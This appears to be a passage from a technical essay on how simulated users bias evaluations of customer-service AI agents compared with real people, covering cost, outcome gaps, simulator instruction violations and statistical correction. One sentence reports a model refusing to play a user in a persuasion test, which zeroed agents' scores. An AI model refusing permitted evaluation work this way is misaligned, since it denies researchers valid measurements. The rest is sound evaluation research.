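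Simulating users saves money and time. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid people to work on maths problems and documents with nine language models. The conversations took more than 20 minutes on average and cost $5.33 or $6.50 each, depending on the task, compared with $0.02 to $0.17 for simulated ones. Annotation cost about $10,000 in total, or $11 for each of the 909 conversations. At these prices, human users would add roughly $840 to $1,700 to the cost of the 157 runs needed to detect a ten-point signed gap. That is several times the cost of the runs if each costs $2, but a modest addition if each costs $50.

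### One agent, several simulated customers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Over three passes through τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The nine-point range is about three standard errors wide, but it is only moderate evidence that the choice of customer model matters, because it comes from three passes per model and is the largest of the six differences between pairs of models.

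They then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o in both roles and picked three tasks at each possible success rate, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. Each participant attempted four of these 18 tasks. They grouped participants by country and, within the United States, by age and dialect. Most groups had about 40 people.

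Seshadri and colleagues summarise the disagreement between people and simulators with a formula borrowed from ECE:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl|s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{sim}}\bigr|,$$

where $s_i$ is the agent's success rate on tasks at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human runs. They call this calibration error, but it doesn't involve the agent's confidence. An agent that always states 0.90 and succeeds half the time with both kinds of user would score a perfect zero, although it is overconfident by 40 points. We will call the measure the outcome gap.

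For US participants, the outcome gap was 15.1 points. The agent's overall success rates were closer, at 45.2% with these participants and 50% with simulated users, because most of the differences cancel out. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

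Part of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the same five runs both sort the tasks and supply the simulated success rates. A task that the agent failed all five times may still have a real chance of success. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, tasks with no successes in five runs would have an average true rate of 14%, and those with five successes would average 86%. This effect alone would produce an outcome gap of about 9 points. It explains about half of the difference on the hardest tasks but hardly any at the 60% level, where the expected rate is 57%, although that level contains only three tasks.

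The same problem affects a test in which Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which the researchers took as a sign of sensitivity to the prompt. But under the same assumption, rerunning the tasks with the original prompt would also have moved about eleven.

The differences between groups of people are more convincing. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap between simulated and human outcomes was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, so a simulator's bias depends on which people it is supposed to represent.

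### 31 simulators and 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations with the agent, GPT-5.2. The same customers were also played by 31 language models, with the same agent.

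The models behaved differently from people. The table shows the share of customer messages with each feature.

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one retail task, a person answered a request for identification with just a name and a postcode, couldn't identify the order when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the user, answered the same request in full sentences, wrote that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

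Cooperative customers make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. That 14-point difference is too large to be due to chance, even though it comes from the most extreme of 31 simulators. The agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people or users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to poor instruction-following rather than realism.

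The outcome gap is less informative here. It was 0.081 between groups of people and below 0.14 for 22 of the 31 simulators. Like ECE, it averages absolute differences, so chance makes it positive even when the groups don't really differ. With five difficulty bins and one conversation per task in each human group, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.09 between two such groups.

Simulated customers also rated the agent differently than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did for being human-like, by 55% of the rating scale, and overall, by 18%, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Of the runs that the benchmark's program marked as failures, people judged 70.6% to be successful, and of those it marked as successes, they judged 33% to be failures or only partial successes. A confidence score calibrated against the program's labels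 therefore doesn't predict whether a customer will think the problem is solved.

Making simulated users sound more human doesn't reliably bring the agent's success rate closer to its rate with real people. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, show frustration and push back. It became less polite, as intended, but the outcome gap rose from 0.18 to 0.29. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer and no added personality, the simulated success rate was off by 21 points. Adding personalities extracted from real conversations increased the error to about 32 points, while the paper's own method, which learns from how people and simulators differ, reduced it to 12.

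### Simulators that break their instructions

A simulated customer can also fail to follow the benchmark's instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested seven models as customers on 375 tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. For each task, a language model turned the customer's private instructions into a list of criteria and then checked every conversation against them. A conversation passed only if the customer met all the criteria.

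The agent's success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the customer, and 24.4% of its successful runs contained at least one violation by the customer. The most common violation, giving information before the agent asked for it, lowered the success rate by about 4 points on average, while abandoning the assigned goal lowered it by 52 points.

In successful runs, early disclosure reduced the agent's tool calls by about one. This can affect confidence estimates even when the outcome is the same, because Zhang and colleagues' calibrator uses the length of a run as an input. If people reveal less at the start than simulators do, a calibrator fitted on simulated conversations could score a normal human conversation as a likely failure.

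A higher price doesn't guarantee better compliance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.184 per conversation and met all the criteria 78% of the time. Gemma-31B cost $0.018 and did so 85% of the time, while the cheapest model, GPT-4.1-mini, cost $0.006 and did so 75% of the time. The judge missed some violations, however. In 54 of 658 telecom runs, the customer skipped a required action, and 23 of those runs still passed every criterion. The scores also don't measure how closely the simulated users resemble people.

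Some models refuse to simulate a user. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Claude Opus 5 would not do so in a persuasion task, so agents scored zero on that task for a reason unrelated to their ability.

### What more simulated runs can't fix

A simulator's bias limits accuracy just as a mismatched log does. If the simulator makes an agent's success rate look $b$ too high or too low, an estimate from $n$ independent simulated runs with outcome variance 0.2 has

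$$\text{mean squared error}=b^2+\frac{0.2}{n}.$$

With a bias of eight points, even an unlimited number of simulated runs is no more accurate than about $0.2/0.08^2\approx31$ runs with people. The table gives the number of human runs that would be as accurate as the simulated runs.

| Simulated runs | Bias of 3 points | 8 points | 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41 | 19 | 8 |
| 200 | 105 | 27 | 10 |
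| 1,000 | 182 | 30 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 222 | 31 | 10 |

Averaging results from several simulators reduces only the errors they don't share. If every simulator overrates the agent by eight points and also has an independent error of five points, averaging ten of them reduces the independent error to 1.6 points but leaves the shared error at eight. Most general-purpose models in Zhou and colleagues' study erred in the same direction, so a shared bias is likely.

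Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for bias from using simulated users. A thousand simulated runs give a margin of about three percentage points either way, so if the simulated success rate is off by eight points, the interval will almost always miss the success rate with people.

### The case for simulation

Simulation is better for comparing agents than for predicting how well one agent will do with people. Developers can test every agent with the same simulated customer on the same tasks, and a bias that shifts two agents' success rates equally doesn't change the difference between them. Developers can also repeat the test after each update, which would be impractical with hundreds of human participants.

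Some evidence suggests that simulated comparisons agree with human ones. Dou and colleagues gave the simulator a profile of each real user and compared its ratings with human ratings across 27 combinations of model and task type. The rank correlation was 0.77 for maths tutoring (95% interval roughly 0.55 to 0.89) and 0.70 for writing (0.44 to 0.85), up from 0.61 and 0.55 without profiles. The intervals are wide because there are only 27 points. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants with one simulator and tested them with others. The drop in performance resembled the one seen with people, so testing with unfamiliar simulators is a useful early check.

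The bias doesn't always cancel, though. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten kinds of fault into simulated users, including favouritism towards one agent. The favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranks, yet none of four existing methods for checking simulators detected it. A new set of checks detected all ten faults, but the researchers had designed it in response to gaps they found in the older methods.

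### A small human sample alongside the simulation

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. This approach could be used to measure an agent's signed gap.

1. Run the agent with simulated users on $N$ tasks, and record its confidence and the outcome of each run.
2. Choose $n$ of the tasks at random and have people attempt them with the same version of the agent. The participants should resemble the expected customers.
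3. Compute the signed gap with people, $\bar g_H$, and the simulated gap on the same $n$ tasks, $\bar g_S$. Their difference estimates the simulator's bias.
4. Adjust the human result for the difficulty of the chosen tasks:

$$\hat g=\bar g_H-\beta(\bar g_S-\bar g_{S,\text{all}}),$$

where $\bar g_{S,\text{all}}$ is the simulated gap on all $N$ tasks. This is a control variate, with the simulated results in place of other agents' results.

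Suppose 500 simulated runs give a gap of +0.05, so the agent looks nearly calibrated. On 60 of those tasks, the gap is +0.20 with people and +0.08 in simulation. With $\beta=0.25$, the estimate is $0.20-0.25\times(0.08-0.05)\approx+0.19$, with a margin of about 0.11 either way, so the agent is clearly overconfident with people.

The best $\beta$ depends on how closely simulated and human results agree task by task, and so far they agree only weakly. Kantharuban and Mueller compared matched pairs of human and simulated runs, and their best simulator's score implies a correlation of about 0.25 between the two outcomes. At that correlation, combining 60 human runs with unlimited simulated ones gives only as much precision as 64 human runs alone. Basic prediction-powered inference sets $\beta=1$, which amounts to subtracting the estimated bias from the full simulated result. This is worse than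 ignoring the simulation unless the correlation exceeds 0.5.

The human sample therefore provides nearly all the information about human users. Sixty human runs can reveal a large bias but not a moderate one. Even with unlimited simulated runs, detecting a 14-point bias with 80% power takes about 80 human runs, and detecting an eight-point bias takes about 245. If the bias stayed the same across agents, measuring it on one could reduce the number of human runs needed for the next, but neither of the two large τ-bench studies tested people with more than one agent.

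### Nobody has yet compared confidence under both kinds of user

Studies of agent confidence on τ²-Bench have used only simulated customers. Bouchard and Chauhan simulated them with GPT-4.1-mini throughout, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) used Kimi-K2.5. The studies with human users measured success, behaviour and ratings, but not the agent's confidence. Apparently no study has tested the same agent's confidence scores with both simulated and human users.

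The error in success rates alone doesn't determine the error in the signed gap, because the agent's confidence may change too. If an agent's mean confidence stayed at 0.80, its signed gap would be +2 points at the highest simulated success rate in Zhou and colleagues' study and +16 points at the success rate with human users. But a confused or impatient customer might also make the agent less confident, which would narrow the difference between the two gaps.

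Ranking could also change. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones, and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the human failures and 40% of the simulated ones. A confidence score that mainly detects the agent's own mistakes might therefore miss more failures with people. Including the customer's messages in a score based on token probabilities creates another problem. Oh and colleagues found that an agent's model assigned very different probabilities to those messages than the model that wrote them, even though both were language models.

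Researchers could run a first test without new human conversations by showing the agent's model the existing transcripts and asking how likely each attempt was to have succeeded, then doing the same with simulated conversations on the same tasks. If 60% of the outcome variance lies between tasks, the 495 human conversations give about as much information as 225 independent runs, enough to detect a signed gap of about eight points. This would test confidence stated after the run, but not confidence the agent reports during the conversation.
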